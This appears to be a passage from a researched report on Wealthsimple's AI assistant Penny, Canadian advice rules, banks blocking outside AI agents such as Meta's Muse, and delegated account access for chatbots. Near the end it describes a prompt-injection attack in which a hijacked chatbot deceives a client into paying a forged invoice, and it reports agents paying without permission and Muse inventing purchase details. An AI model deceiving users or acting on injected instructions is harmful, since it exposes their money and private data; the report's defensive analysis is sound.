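If a client asked Penny to invest $500 in something safe and Penny filled in an order for a particular fund, the draft itself could be a recommendation, even if Penny never wrote that the fund was a good choice. The client's approval would authorize the trade but wouldn't change whether Penny had recommended the fund.

CIRO is less strict about tools that help clients make their own decisions. It generally doesn't treat a tool's results as recommendations if the client supplies all the inputs, the tool doesn't endorse a specific decision, and the broker explains that the results are generic. Penny's answers may not meet these conditions, because the assistant is supposed to draw on what Wealthsimple already knows about the client. This doesn't make them illegal, and CIRO lets brokers use a client's information in alerts about things like idle cash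 or excessive trading. But the more an answer depends on the client's own holdings and goals, the more it may sound like personal advice.

The guidance also calls for objective criteria and results that clients can reproduce. A search for the cheapest bond funds meets that standard if ordinary software sorts the funds. A language model might describe the same portfolio as "fairly concentrated" one day and "well diversified" the next, and the client couldn't trace the difference to any rule. Wealthsimple could reduce this problem by having software calculate measures such as concentration and limiting the model to explaining them.

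Brokers may combine several tools, but the result must not amount to the personal service of a full-service adviser. This seems the hardest condition for an assistant to meet. A client could describe their goals, learn that people with similar goals often hold 80 per cent in shares, filter the funds by cost and ask Penny to prepare an order for the first on the list. Each answer might be acceptable on its own, but the client may still feel that Penny chose the fund.

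CIRO lists requests for personal recommendations among the "red flags" that a self-directed account may not be appropriate for a client. Most brokers rarely see what their clients are wondering about, but Wealthsimple will store its clients' conversations with Penny. If someone asks every week whether to sell, the company might have to suggest a managed account or a human adviser. That could be good for the client, but Wealthsimple would also have an interest in making the suggestion because it charges a fee for managing money.

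The same conflict arises with the company's own investment products, such as its direct indexes, which are portfolios of individual shares that follow an index. CIRO says promoting a self-directed broker's own or affiliated products would generally always create a conflict that the broker must avoid. Penny therefore can't promote these products in a self-directed account.

### How Wealthsimple classifies the answers

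In its general AI Disclosure, Wealthsimple classifies everything its AI services produce as information and education, not as "financial, legal, tax or investment advice, signals or recommendations". It applies the same description to a feature called Digital Advice. It has not published a separate classification for Penny.

The Canadian Press was less careful, reporting that Penny could give "advice" on questions like how to maximize RRSP contributions. The reporter may have chosen that word, but many clients would probably also describe the answer as advice.

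Under CIRO's test, Wealthsimple's label helps only if it affects what a reasonable client understands. A short notice beside an answer about a share might make the client less likely to take the answer as an endorsement. A paragraph in the terms of service that the client accepted months earlier would have much less effect, and neither could stop a reasonable client from taking "yes, sell it" as a recommendation. CIRO recommends repeating important disclaimers next to the tools they concern.

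In the disclosure, Wealthsimple also tells clients not to rely on the AI services for financial, investment or trading decisions. That fits poorly with its promotion of Penny for planning contributions and preparing trades. It would be more useful to tell clients which parts of an answer they can rely on. A share count that software reads from the account is much more dependable than a model's explanation of why the price fell.

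### How the regulators approach AI

Canada has no separate securities law for AI assistants. *CSA Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348* (2024), by staff of the provincial regulators in the Canadian Securities Administrators, explains that securities law applies to the activity, whatever technology a firm uses. A chatbot therefore may not recommend a share in a self-directed account if a human employee would be barred from doing so.

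The notice creates no new duties, but it indicates that the regulators expect firms to test AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and have people check inputs or outputs where appropriate. A system that automates trades needs different checks from one that only gathers information. The regulators also hold firms responsible for what their technology produces. Under Wealthsimple's contracts with clients, however, AI-generated content is not "information provided by Wealthsimple". That wording may matter in a dispute with a client, but it doesn't change the company's duties to its regulators.

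The staff also warn against "AI washing", or exaggerating what AI can do to attract investors. A firm could get into trouble either by advertising an assistant as a financial expert or by describing its personal recommendations as only educational.

In its compliance report for 2026, CIRO told brokers that its examiners would ask them how they use AI in their operations and review the controls that keep it working as designed. Brokers must consider whether using AI for their regulatory duties is a big enough change that they must notify CIRO in advance. CIRO also invites brokers to discuss planned tools with it, but Wealthsimple doesn't appear to have said whether it did so for Penny.

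Wealthsimple could in principle offer an assistant that gives real advice, with the duties that involves. Canadian regulators have let firms advise clients online for more than a decade, and Wealthsimple began as one of those firms. But CIRO has no dedicated framework for members that do this, so they rely on exemptions and special conditions. CIRO is now reviewing whether its rules hinder affordable, tailored advice online. For clients who can't afford an adviser, the outcome of that review could matter more than the limits on what a self-directed broker may say.

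### An RRSP contribution that is too large

CIRO's ban mostly doesn't apply to questions about how much to put into an RRSP, because telling someone how much they can contribute doesn't endorse any security, though choosing what to buy with the money would. A wrong answer about contributions can still cost the customer a lot of money.

New RRSP room is 18 per cent of the previous year's earned income, up to an annual maximum of $33,810 for 2026 and $35,390 for 2027. A workplace pension reduces the new room. A client who earned $90,000 in 2026 and has no pension or unused room gets $16,200 of new room ($90,000 × 18%) on 1 January 2027.

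In March, the client puts $9,000 into an RRSP at a credit union, which leaves $7,200 of contribution room. In April, they ask an assistant to max out their RRSP. If the assistant can't see the credit union contribution, it will prepare a contribution of $16,200. If the client approves it, they will have contributed $25,200, which is $9,000 over the limit.

After the $2,000 allowance, the tax is ($9,000 − $2,000) × 1% = $70 for each month-end that the excess remains in the plan. A client who notices in June and withdraws the excess before the end of the month pays $140, for April and May. If nobody notices, the tax reaches $630 by the end of December. New room on 1 January 2028 would then absorb the excess, assuming the client's income hasn't fallen much, but the client would have $9,000 less room for that year's contributions.

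The client also has to file a special tax return within 90 days of the end of the year. The Canada Revenue Agency can cancel the tax if the excess came from a reasonable error and the client is taking steps to remove it. Trusting an assistant's figure might count as a reasonable error, but Wealthsimple's warning not to rely on such figures could weaken the client's case.

"Max out my RRSP by March" usually refers to the deadline for contributions deductible from the previous year's income. Suppose the client had the same $16,200 of room for 2026, put $9,000 into the credit union plan that year, and let the assistant add $16,200 in February 2027. The new room that opened in January would prevent any penalty, but the client could deduct only $7,200 of the February contribution for 2026. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the refund would be $2,700 smaller than expected, although the client could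 deduct the other $9,000 later.

The arithmetic is easy, so a better language model wouldn't fix this. The assistant needs to ask whether the client has contributed anywhere else. The limit on the client's latest notice of assessment, the government's summary of their tax return, is a good starting point, but it doesn't account for contributions made since that return. A client who copies the official figure into the chat could still get a wrong answer.

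### How accurate AI guidance is

The British consumer group Which? found almost the same mistake in a 2025 test. It put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools and had experts rate the answers. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't correct the figure and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. The overall ratings, which measured the quality of the answers rather than the share that were correct, ranged from 55 per cent for Meta AI to 71 per cent for Perplexity.

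Tax returns were harder for language models. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock, Molisee and colleagues gave models all the information they needed to complete 51 fairly simple American tax returns, and even the best model got fewer than a third of them entirely right. The models misread tax tables, miscalculated amounts and misjudged who qualified for credits. Newer models would probably do much better, but there is little reason to use one for this work, because ordinary tax software already looks up tables correctly and Wealthsimple has its own tax software.

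Investment suggestions are harder to grade because nobody knows in advance which shares will rise. *Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) therefore examined the risks and costs of portfolios suggested by language models. Across four studies, the models suggested portfolios that were too concentrated in certain countries and industries, followed recent trends, relied on active investing and cost more in fees. Instructions meant to correct these biases helped only partly.

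That result supports CIRO's distinction between explaining investments and choosing them. A model that tends to recommend popular American technology shares could steer many clients into similar investments at once, though each portfolio might look reasonable on its own.

All three tests used models that companies have since replaced, and none had access to a client's accounts. The 2026 banking tests described earlier used much newer models, but they measured whether agents could complete account tasks, not whether their financial guidance was sound. Wealthsimple could test Penny more usefully by asking it the same Canadian questions after each model change, leaving some facts out of the questions, and counting how often Penny notices the gap.

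### Whether investors follow AI advice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, a 2024 study by the Ontario Securities Commission, participants divided a hypothetical sum among shares, fixed-income investments and cash. Each received a suggestion that supposedly came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool.

Canadians in the study followed the AI's suggestion about as closely as the human's. They followed suggestions from the human with the AI tool most closely, though the differences were modest. They showed no clear aversion to AI advice, which suggests that many clients would take Penny's answers seriously.

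The experiment is limited because the money wasn't real and participants saw a single suggestion instead of having a conversation. A client might trust an assistant more after it has correctly prepared their rent payment for a year, or less after it gets one wrong. The study also doesn't show how people respond when an assistant gives facts but refuses to make a recommendation, which is what Penny will have to do.

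The commission then studied scams. Participants invested 22 per cent more in scams made more convincing with AI than in conventional scams. A simulated browser tool that flagged suspicious offers reduced the amount they invested by 31 per cent, while teaching people about scams beforehand reduced it by 10 per cent. A well-timed warning from an assistant might therefore help.

CIRO has also studied how decision-making tools affect high-risk investing and planned to publish the results by the summer of 2026. Such research is more relevant to Penny than the 2024 experiment, because it matters how the tools change self-directed investors' trades, not only whom those investors trust.

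### Faster trades

Mobile trades on Wealthsimple now take two steps instead of eight, which saves 17 seconds per trade, according to Blake. Blake also reports in *First Look* (2026) that the rebuilt app, due in early 2027, will have a trading screen that opens with an upward swipe.

The shorter process saves less than three and a half minutes a year for someone who buys a fund once a month, and almost five hours for someone who makes 1,000 trades a year. It therefore benefits frequent traders most, and Wealthsimple already has many of them. The company claims, citing the research firm Investor Economics, that its clients made more self-directed trades between January and June 2026 than any other Canadian broker's clients did.

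Frequent trading has usually been bad for individual investors. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Odean examined 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The most active fifth earned 11.4 per cent a year, compared with 16.4 per cent for the average household and 17.9 per cent for the market. Before trading costs, the active investors earned about the same returns as the others.

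That last finding makes the study less relevant to a broker with no commissions, because much of the high cost of trading in the 1990s has disappeared. But Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2009) studied the entire Taiwanese market and found that trading lowered individual investors' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, and only about two-thirds of that loss came from commissions and transaction taxes. The rest came from poor choices of what to trade and when, which free trading doesn't prevent.

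Barber and Odean (2002) studied the effect of easier trading by following 1,607 investors who switched from trading by phone to trading online. Before switching, the investors had beaten the market by more than two percentage points a year. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and lagged the market by more than three points a year. Luck probably explains some of the decline, since people who had just done well were more likely to switch, but it can't easily explain why they also traded more.

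Going from a phone call to a website was a much bigger change than saving 17 seconds, but a small delay can matter when someone is reacting to a price moving on the screen. In an earlier Ontario experiment, from 2022, participants who received points for trading made 39 per cent more trades than those who didn't, even though the points were worth very little. CIRO now mentions such rewards as a possible conflict of interest, and says brokers should generally avoid tools that increase trading without a clear benefit to the client.

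A faster order screen has a clear benefit, so it probably doesn't break that rule. An assistant that ended every answer about a share with an offer to prepare a trade would be harder to defend. If a client asks why a stock fell 8 per cent, a "Sell now" button below the explanation prompts them to decide whether to sell, when they had only asked about the fall.

Mistakes can also cost more with riskier products. Blake reports that clients have placed $24 billion in options trades since Wealthsimple removed its fees on American equity options last year. The company also planned a late-November launch of perpetual futures, which let people bet on an asset's price with borrowed money at any hour. With ten times leverage, a 10 per cent move against the client wipes out their stake. Wealthsimple has not said whether Penny will prepare trades in either product. Its AI Disclosure mentions AI-powered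 options analysis, which it describes as purely educational.

Unlike a payment, even an ordinary share order can change in cost before the client approves it. If Penny prepares an order for 100 shares in the evening, when the price is $50, and the stock opens at $54 the next morning, the client could pay $5,400 instead of $5,000. A limit order, which sets the highest price the client will pay, would prevent that. The approval screen should show the order type and a current price as well as the number of shares.

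### Simple tools and regular investing

Low costs and simple tools also help people who rarely trade. At a broker that charges $9.95 per trade, someone who invests $200 a month loses almost 5 per cent of each contribution to commission, or $119.40 a year. With free trades, the whole $2,400 is invested. A beginner who gives up on an eight-step order may also be worse off than one who completes a two-step order.

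Research on workplace pensions strongly supports this argument and suggests that small obstacles stop many people from saving. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea found that many more employees joined an American company's retirement plan when it enrolled them automatically, even though they could leave at any time.

In the same research, those employees saved more because they didn't have to act, which suggests that speed isn't the main factor. Once a client has set up a standing monthly purchase, it takes no further time and doesn't tempt them to react to the news. Wealthsimple already offers something similar in self-directed accounts. Under its *Automated Investing Disclosure*, clients choose the securities and targets, and software makes the trades that keep the account in line with those choices.

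Penny could make such plans easier to set up, and Wealthsimple says it will do this for recurring investments. It could also slow down clients who trade too much. CIRO explicitly allows alerts about excessive trading, so Penny might tell someone preparing an order that they have bought and sold the same stock six times this month, and show what those trades earned or lost. Wealthsimple could test the alert by showing it to a random group of frequent traders and comparing their trades and returns with those of the rest.

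## Why Canada's largest banks block outside AI agents

Nine days before Wealthsimple announced Penny, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) told its customers that it would block outside AI agents from their accounts. The decision affects RBC customers who want an agent such as Meta's Muse to pay bills from their chequing accounts. It doesn't directly affect Penny, which moves only money held at Wealthsimple.

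### How the restrictions spread

American banks restricted AI agents before Canadian banks did. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* says, citing Axios, that banks found AI agents in customers' accounts, some of them trying to make transactions. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo responded by blocking agents and changing their terms of service. Earlier in October, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, had said the brokerage was stopping unauthorized agents that tried to move clients' money, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026). By 28 October, Bank of America was also telling customers to stop giving agents their passwords (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*).

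There is little public evidence behind these moves. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and no bank appears to have published how many agents it found or how much money customers lost. An agent found in an account may also have been doing what the customer asked.

RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, told Bloomberg TV in the third week of October that the bank was considering blocking Muse. The bank went ahead with the block on 27 October. Naim Kazmi, head of technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, head of personal banking, sent a memo to all staff. RBC posted an article for customers the same day, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

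A day later, on 28 October, BMO spokesperson John Fenton said that the bank "does not permit" agents to use its digital properties or make transactions (The Canadian Press, *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns*, 2026). The rule may have been in place before then.

Reports differ on when TD decided to block outside AI agents. The bank had not answered The Canadian Press by the afternoon of 28 October, but the next morning Lagerquist (2026), in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, listed it among the banks with a block. Forster (2026), in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*, dates the decision to 4 November, the day TD announced it on its own website. The reports can both be right, because TD may have told a reporter its policy before publishing it.

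| Bank | When its position became public | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| RBC | 27 October | Direct access to anything behind the customer's login |
| BMO | 28 October | Access to its digital properties, and transactions |
| CIBC | By 29 October | Direct access to accounts |
| TD | By 29 October, with its own announcement on 4 November | Direct access to accounts |
| Scotiabank | No block reported | – |
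| National Bank | No block reported | – |

Scotiabank and National Bank had not yet commented when The Canadian Press published its report. Two weeks later, *Canada's Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* (Strickland, 2026) still named only the other four. Chouiekh's phrase on 5 November, "most of Canada's major banks", therefore seems to mean four of the six. The other two may have milder limits, since Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* reported on 28 October that some large banks were banning agents while others were taking first steps to limit them.

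RBC's and BMO's policies are probably more alike than their wording. RBC's block applies to "authenticated" properties, so an agent can presumably still read the mortgage rates on its public website. BMO's statement could cover public pages too, but BMO says it aims to protect clients, which suggests that the policy is mainly about their accounts.

### Meta's Muse

The agent that most of these reports mention is Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. People give it tasks in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta runs each user's agent and stores that user's data on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software.

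Muse topped the App Store charts within days, as PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) reports, and had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. One user said on social media that it had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another said it had negotiated a lower internet bill. RBC announced its block seven weeks after the American launch, so the bank had little time to see how agents behaved before deciding.

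Muse's access to bank accounts varies by country. Strickland says it can withdraw money, transfer funds and pay bills. In FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said the British version, released in November, can't yet access any financial information.

Some Meta employees have had trouble with Muse, Meta's AI agent, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), which draws on internal company posts. One employee, who normally got fishing weather from Muse, received a message with a Capital One balance of US$2,722.58 and a Charles Schwab balance of US$5,899.57. He had never told Muse about any bank account and feared the figures were another person's.

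The balances may have been real, but Muse had also given users made-up information about purchases, so it could have invented them. Either explanation would worry a bank, because Muse would have leaked private data if the balances were real, and a customer could make a payment relying on money that doesn't exist if they were not.

### Credential sharing and screen scraping, step by step

An agent without an official connection to a bank has to use the website meant for people. This usually takes five steps:

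1. The customer gives the agent their banking username and password, which is called credential sharing.
2. The agent's maker stores them, because the agent will need them again next week.
3. The agent opens the bank's login page in a browser and enters them. If the bank sends a one-time code, the customer passes it on.
4. The agent reads balances and transactions off the pages. This is screen scraping.
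5. To pay a bill, it goes to the payment page, fills in the form and presses the button.

Budgeting apps have done the first four steps for years. A traditional scraper follows a script written for one bank's website, and it fails when the bank moves a button. A language model can read an unfamiliar page much as a person would, so one agent can work on thousands of websites, including payment pages that nobody prepared it for.

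A customer who gives an AI agent their banking password gives it access to everything. They can't let it see the chequing account but not the mortgage, or limit its payments to $200. An agent asked only to add up grocery spending also gets the power to empty the account. Changing the password cuts the agent off, along with any other program that relies on that password.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's Muse agent keeps passwords and card numbers in a "secure credential store" that the agent can't read, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). In such a design, ordinary software would enter the password before the language model took over. That should stop a malicious web page from tricking the model into revealing the password, but it doesn't limit what the model can do once inside the account, and the customer has still given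 the password to another company.

### Customer, agent or thief

A bank can check who is logging in by looking at the password, the device, the location, and how fast someone types or moves the mouse. These signals separate customers from thieves fairly well, because a thief with a stolen password usually logs in from an unfamiliar device and location.

An agent running on Meta's computers can look much like a thief to a bank. It enters the right password but logs in from an unfamiliar device, in a location that doesn't match the customer's phone, and acts faster than a person could. One-time codes help less than they used to, because customers will give them to an agent they want to use or to a fraudster who has fooled them.

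Agents also make a bank's existing fraud alarms less useful. If a bank sees 100 automated logins with correct passwords in a day, and thieves make 50 of them, it can easily decide to block all 100. If another 9,900 customers start using agents, thieves make only 50 of 10,000 automated logins. The bank must then either let the thieves in or turn away 9,950 customers who gave their agents permission. If it bans agents, it can keep treating every automated login as suspicious.

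A ban is easier to enforce against some agents than others. Muse works from Meta's virtual machines, whose internet addresses a bank could learn to recognize. An agent that runs on the customer's own laptop uses the customer's usual device and location, so it is harder to detect. A bank that tries to block it may also block customers who use password managers or software for blind users, because those tools can fill in forms as quickly as an agent.

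Agents could make this simpler by identifying themselves. Amazon, which blocked Muse from its shop on 20 September, complained that Muse didn't. It also said that Muse appeared to keep customers' credentials and scrape their account data, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Meta AI智能体Muse爆红后陷“三重危机* (2026). A name alone would not be enough, since a thief's program could use the name Muse. The agent would need a digital signature that only its maker can produce. Even then, the bank would know whose agent it was but not what the customer had told it to do.

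### The banks' reasons

RBC says it decided after a full security review of the technology. Kazmi and Nielsen wrote in their memo that the risks to clients include unexpected actions by an agent and legal liability. In the article for customers, the bank cited fraud and consumer harm. McKay wrote on LinkedIn that RBC appreciates how AI can save people time but that "nothing is more important than the security of client information."

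RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier acknowledged that the block might disappoint a small portion of clients who use these tools. His comment confirms that some RBC customers were already using agents, and suggests that the bank expected to lose little business over the decision.

The security argument for blocking agents is strong when they log in with customers' passwords. The tests described earlier found that agents sometimes pay without permission and that hidden text occasionally misleads them. Wealthsimple can prevent Penny from sending money on its own, but a bank can't impose that limit on an agent using a customer's login because its systems treat the agent as the customer.

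The banks have said less in public about privacy, though all four told Strickland that direct access could put clients' data and money at serious risk. Online banking shows a customer's debts, salary and the names of the people they pay. An agent that reads those pages may leave copies on its maker's computers, where the bank can't protect them. Zuckerberg has promised a more secure version of Muse in which "even Meta can't access the information", which implies that Meta can access it in the ordinary version.

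A bank's lawyers may care most about liability. The fraud guarantee in RBC's *Always Practice Safe Banking* excludes people who shared a password, but that exclusion is hard to apply if a customer denies sharing one and the bank's records show only a correct login.

British banks have made the same complaint more openly. David Postings, who heads the industry group UK Finance, asked in a speech why a bank should bear the whole loss when a fraud starts on a technology platform whose AI helped complete the payment. He wants platforms to pay a share and governments to settle the question before business models become entrenched. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a sandbox, a supervised trial for new products, which gave Meta a good chance to reassure the banks about Muse. The regulator's innovation head has said that Meta declined to test Muse there.

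Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, had raised similar concerns in September in a joint report on shopping agents. They warned that an agent might buy the wrong item, spend too much, or steer a customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. They asked for agents to identify themselves and for rules on who is responsible, but they didn't call for a ban. They also wanted consumers and merchants to be free to choose which AI shopping services they use.

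### What the banking supervisor has asked for

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has urged institutions to verify AI agents' identities and restrict the agents' access to sensitive information, according to Chouiekh.

This is advice, and it doesn't appear to require a ban, because an institution that rejects every agent has no reason to verify an agent's identity. The advice may also be partly about agents that banks use themselves, such as for customer service, since those need access to sensitive information too.

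For now, though, a block is the simplest way to follow it. A bank can't verify an agent that logs in under a customer's name, and it can't restrict the agent's access without restricting the customer's. To allow some agents, a bank would first have to build a separate way for them to connect. OSFI doesn't supervise Wealthsimple Payments Inc., which isn't a bank.

### The case against the blocks

The practical objection to blocking agents is that customers will use them anyway. Deutsch told Chouiekh that Canadians already do, and RBC's statement supports her. A customer whose agent stops working at RBC might give up on it, but might also switch to one the bank can't detect. The bank would then know less about the account's activity than before.

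Blocking also keeps customers and their data with the banks. Suppose a customer has $8,000 in a chequing account that pays no interest. An agent could notice this and move the money to an account elsewhere that pays 2.5 per cent, earning the customer $200 a year. If 100,000 customers did the same, their bank would lose $800 million in cheap deposits. FintecDaily lists lost deposits, along with fraud, among British banks' deeper worries about agents. Canadian banks have not given this as a reason for blocking them, but they too benefit from keeping deposits.

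Amazon also blocked an outside agent, Muse, arguing that it should ask permission, as a delivery app does before it lists a restaurant. Amazon said that an agent could bypass the recommendations it builds from customers' browsing and purchases to help sell products. A bank's position is somewhat different because it owes the money in an account to the customer, who can normally decide where that money goes.

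PYMNTS reports that, unlike the banks, several companies that handle payments gave Muse access, including PayPal, Shopify and Stripe. Ticketmaster did too. These companies have more to gain than the banks because they earn money when an agent buys something. They may also face less risk, because a purchase through a checkout exposes one payment, while a banking password exposes all of the customer's accounts at that bank.

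The banks can point out that they already let customers share data with other companies. In 2020, TD agreed to send customer data to the financial technology company Finicity through application programming interfaces, which let companies' software exchange data directly. Mastercard's *TD creates North American data access agreement with Finicity* describes this as a way to end customers' need to share passwords. RBC made a similar agreement with Envestnet Yodlee, whose platform serves more than 1,500 outside applications, according to Wealth Professional's *RBC deepens its digital service commitment with data access partnerships*. RBC's block applies to agents with direct access, so it doesn't seem to cover these connections.

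But these agreements only cover data, so they don't let an outside program pay a bill. American banks have a similar limit. *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions* (Chastain, 2026) reports that they let customers connect budgeting apps such as Quicken, but that most require a person to log in before money moves. The banks that signed the data agreements also chose their partners and negotiated the terms. A small company with a good agent but no agreement is in a much weaker position. This is one reason for a legal right to share financial data, which Canada's consumer-driven banking framework aims to create.

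Public criticism of the Canadian blocks has been mild so far. Kevin Andrews, a technology blogger in Newfoundland, told Strickland that people shouldn't have to choose between useful financial technology and protecting their banking information. He wants services to get "access to only what they need", which is as much an argument against sharing passwords as against banning agents. No Canadian consumer group appears to have taken a public position.

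Meta doesn't appear to have replied to the Canadian banks either. In Britain, its spokesperson said the company was still talking to regulators about how to offer financial features legally. Natalie Lewis, a partner at the London law firm Travers Smith, thinks the main obstacle there is payment rules that assume a human authorizes each payment. Meta can't remove that obstacle by improving Muse's security.

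### The banks' own assistants

The banks are building AI tools for their own customers while keeping other companies' agents out. BMO plans an assistant in its app that will pay bills, send e-Transfers to friends and remind customers of scheduled transactions. Mat Mehrotra, who runs its Canadian personal and business banking, described his "dream AI use case" as putting AI in clients' hands for simple, everyday tasks. The planned assistant sounds a lot like Penny, but BMO has not said when it will be ready or whether customers will have to approve each payment.

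RBC's *artificial intelligence* page promotes NOMI, a set of features that use AI and customers' data to help customers track their finances. TD's assistant, Clari, still sends customers to a form to make an e-Transfer. Neither can do what Muse does across many websites, but customers who can't use Muse at their bank have one more reason to try them.

The banks' security argument isn't necessarily a pretext, because a bank's own assistant is easier to secure. It needs no password, and the bank can choose its functions, record what it does and switch it off. Security and commercial interest both favour the bank's own product, so the decision to block outside agents doesn't show which mattered more.

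The banks' motives will be easier to judge once agents can connect without passwords, through a channel that limits them to reading certain accounts or preparing payments for approval. Such a channel would address most of the objections in RBC's memo. If the banks then admit outside agents on reasonable terms, security was probably their main concern. The competition argument will look much stronger if they still refuse, or charge fees that only a few large companies can afford.

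### Where Wealthsimple stands

Wealthsimple agrees with the banks that customers shouldn't share their passwords. An unknown agent that logs in with a client's password would create the same problems at Wealthsimple as at RBC.

Wealthsimple disagrees with the big banks about excluding outside AI programs altogether. From early 2027, it plans to give ChatGPT and Claude authorized access to the accounts of clients who connect them. These programs will be able to view accounts and prepare transactions, which clients will approve with Wealthsimple. This plan is compatible with the banks' ban on agents that use a customer's login, because it gives agents another way to connect, although Chouiekh's headline contrasts the company with the banks.

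Wealthsimple also has more to gain from openness than a large bank does, because many of the customers it hopes to attract keep their main accounts elsewhere and it needs data from those accounts. Services like Flinks and Plaid, which supply that data, have often used the customer's bank password when a bank offered no better connection. Wealthsimple may therefore find it easier to apply its objection to sharing passwords to its own accounts than to accounts at other companies.

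The two policies could conflict over linked accounts. Suppose a client connects both an RBC account and Claude to Wealthsimple. If Wealthsimple lets Claude see linked accounts, Claude will be able to read the client's RBC transactions without logging in to RBC, and the bank's block would not detect it. Wealthsimple doesn't appear to have said whether it will allow this.

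## How ChatGPT and Claude are to connect to accounts

Wealthsimple plans to let clients connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts from early 2027 and use them to prepare transactions, without giving either a banking password. The company has published few details, but several brokers already offer similar connections and explain how they work.

### What Wealthsimple has announced

Blake reports that clients will choose how much access each tool gets and approve each connection during setup, and that "critical actions will get an extra check". Chouiekh says clients will also have to approve transactions within Wealthsimple, so approval in ChatGPT alone shouldn't be enough to send money.

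It isn't clear which actions count as critical. If every transaction does, the extra check may just be the client's approval. Or certain payments might require a stricter check, such as a face scan before the first payment to a new payee. Penny needs approval for every action, even one that moves no money, but a connected chatbot might be able to make minor changes, like renaming a savings goal, without asking.

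Wealthsimple has not published a list of permissions, so clients can't tell yet whether they will be able to show ChatGPT a chequing account but hide an RRSP, or whether "transactions" will include e-Transfers as well as trades. The company also hasn't said how long a connection will last, or how its guarantee against unauthorized transactions will apply when a chatbot is connected.

### Delegated access, step by step

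Delegated access is a connection that the client authorizes at the financial institution. It gives another program limited rights and no password, and the client can cancel it. Suppose a client wants ChatGPT to read their chequing account and prepare e-Transfers, but not see their investments. With the usual method, which Wealthsimple may or may not follow exactly, this would take six steps:

1. The client selects Wealthsimple in ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT opens Wealthsimple's login page in a browser and passes on the list of permissions it wants.
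2. The client logs in on that page. ChatGPT never sees the password or passkey.
3. Wealthsimple shows the requested permissions. The client allows the chequing account and e-Transfer drafts and leaves out the investments.
4. Wealthsimple sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a one-time code. ChatGPT's servers exchange the code for an access token, a long string of characters tied to the permissions the client chose.
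5. ChatGPT sends the token with every request. If it asks for the chequing balance, Wealthsimple's software checks that the token is valid and covers that account, then returns the balance. If it asks for the RRSP balance, the software refuses.
6. When the client no longer wants the connection, they revoke it in Wealthsimple's settings. The token stops working, but the client's password and other connections don't change.

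The check in step 5 runs at the financial institution, so the limits hold even if the chatbot makes a mistake or someone takes control of it. Questrade, a Toronto broker that already offers such a connection, tells clients that it, not the AI agent, enforces the permissions.

Someone who steals a token can use it until it expires or the client revokes it. Companies therefore often make access tokens expire quickly, sometimes within an hour, and let the connected program request new ones. A stolen token that can only read one chequing account for an hour is much less dangerous than a stolen password.

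The usual standard for these steps is OAuth, which many people have used to let an app read their Google calendar. OAuth handles permission, but a chatbot also needs a list of the functions it can call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic originally developed, provides a way to share that list. A company runs an MCP server that lists its functions, and any chatbot that supports the standard can call them. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the functions the American broker offers, including ones to view a portfolio, simulate an order and place it. Penny probably uses a similar list, but only Penny can call those functions.

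Wealthsimple doesn't appear to have named either standard. It will probably use both, because ChatGPT and Claude already support them and the brokers described below chose MCP.

Truthifi, a company that links financial accounts to chatbots, already has instructions for connecting Wealthsimple to ChatGPT. The client authorizes ChatGPT at Truthifi through OAuth, then connects Wealthsimple through a data service, Plaid or Yodlee. The second step seems to rely on the client's Wealthsimple login, so using OAuth in the first step doesn't guarantee that the client avoids sharing a password. A direct connection from Wealthsimple would remove both Truthifi and the data service from the process.

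### What a chatbot could do at each permission level

An institution can let a chatbot read balances, prepare transactions or execute them. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets an agent check account balances and make practice trades by default. The customer has to add one permission for live trades and another for withdrawals.

A chatbot that can only read accounts can't move money, but it can still give a wrong answer. For example, if a client shares a chequing account with $6,000 but not a credit card with $4,500 owing, the chatbot may tell them they can afford a $3,000 holiday. Sharing less protects the client's privacy but makes this kind of mistake more likely.

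An attacker who takes control of the chatbot, for example through prompt injection on a web page, could learn what the client owns and whom the client pays. The attacker might find that the client owes a roofer $8,400 next week and send a forged invoice for that amount. The client could then lose the money even though the chatbot never had permission to pay anyone.

A chatbot preparing a transaction could enter the wrong payee or amount by mistake, but the client can still reject the draft. A compromised chatbot is harder to deal with because it also controls the conversation before the approval. It could tell the client that their roofer has changed banks, so that an unfamiliar account number on the approval screen looks right.

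Wealthsimple can't stop ChatGPT from writing that, but it controls its own approval screen, where it could warn the client that they have never paid this account before. The chatbot can't remove the warning or press the approve button. If clients approved payments inside the chat, Wealthsimple would have to rely on the chatbot to show the right details and report the client's answer accurately.

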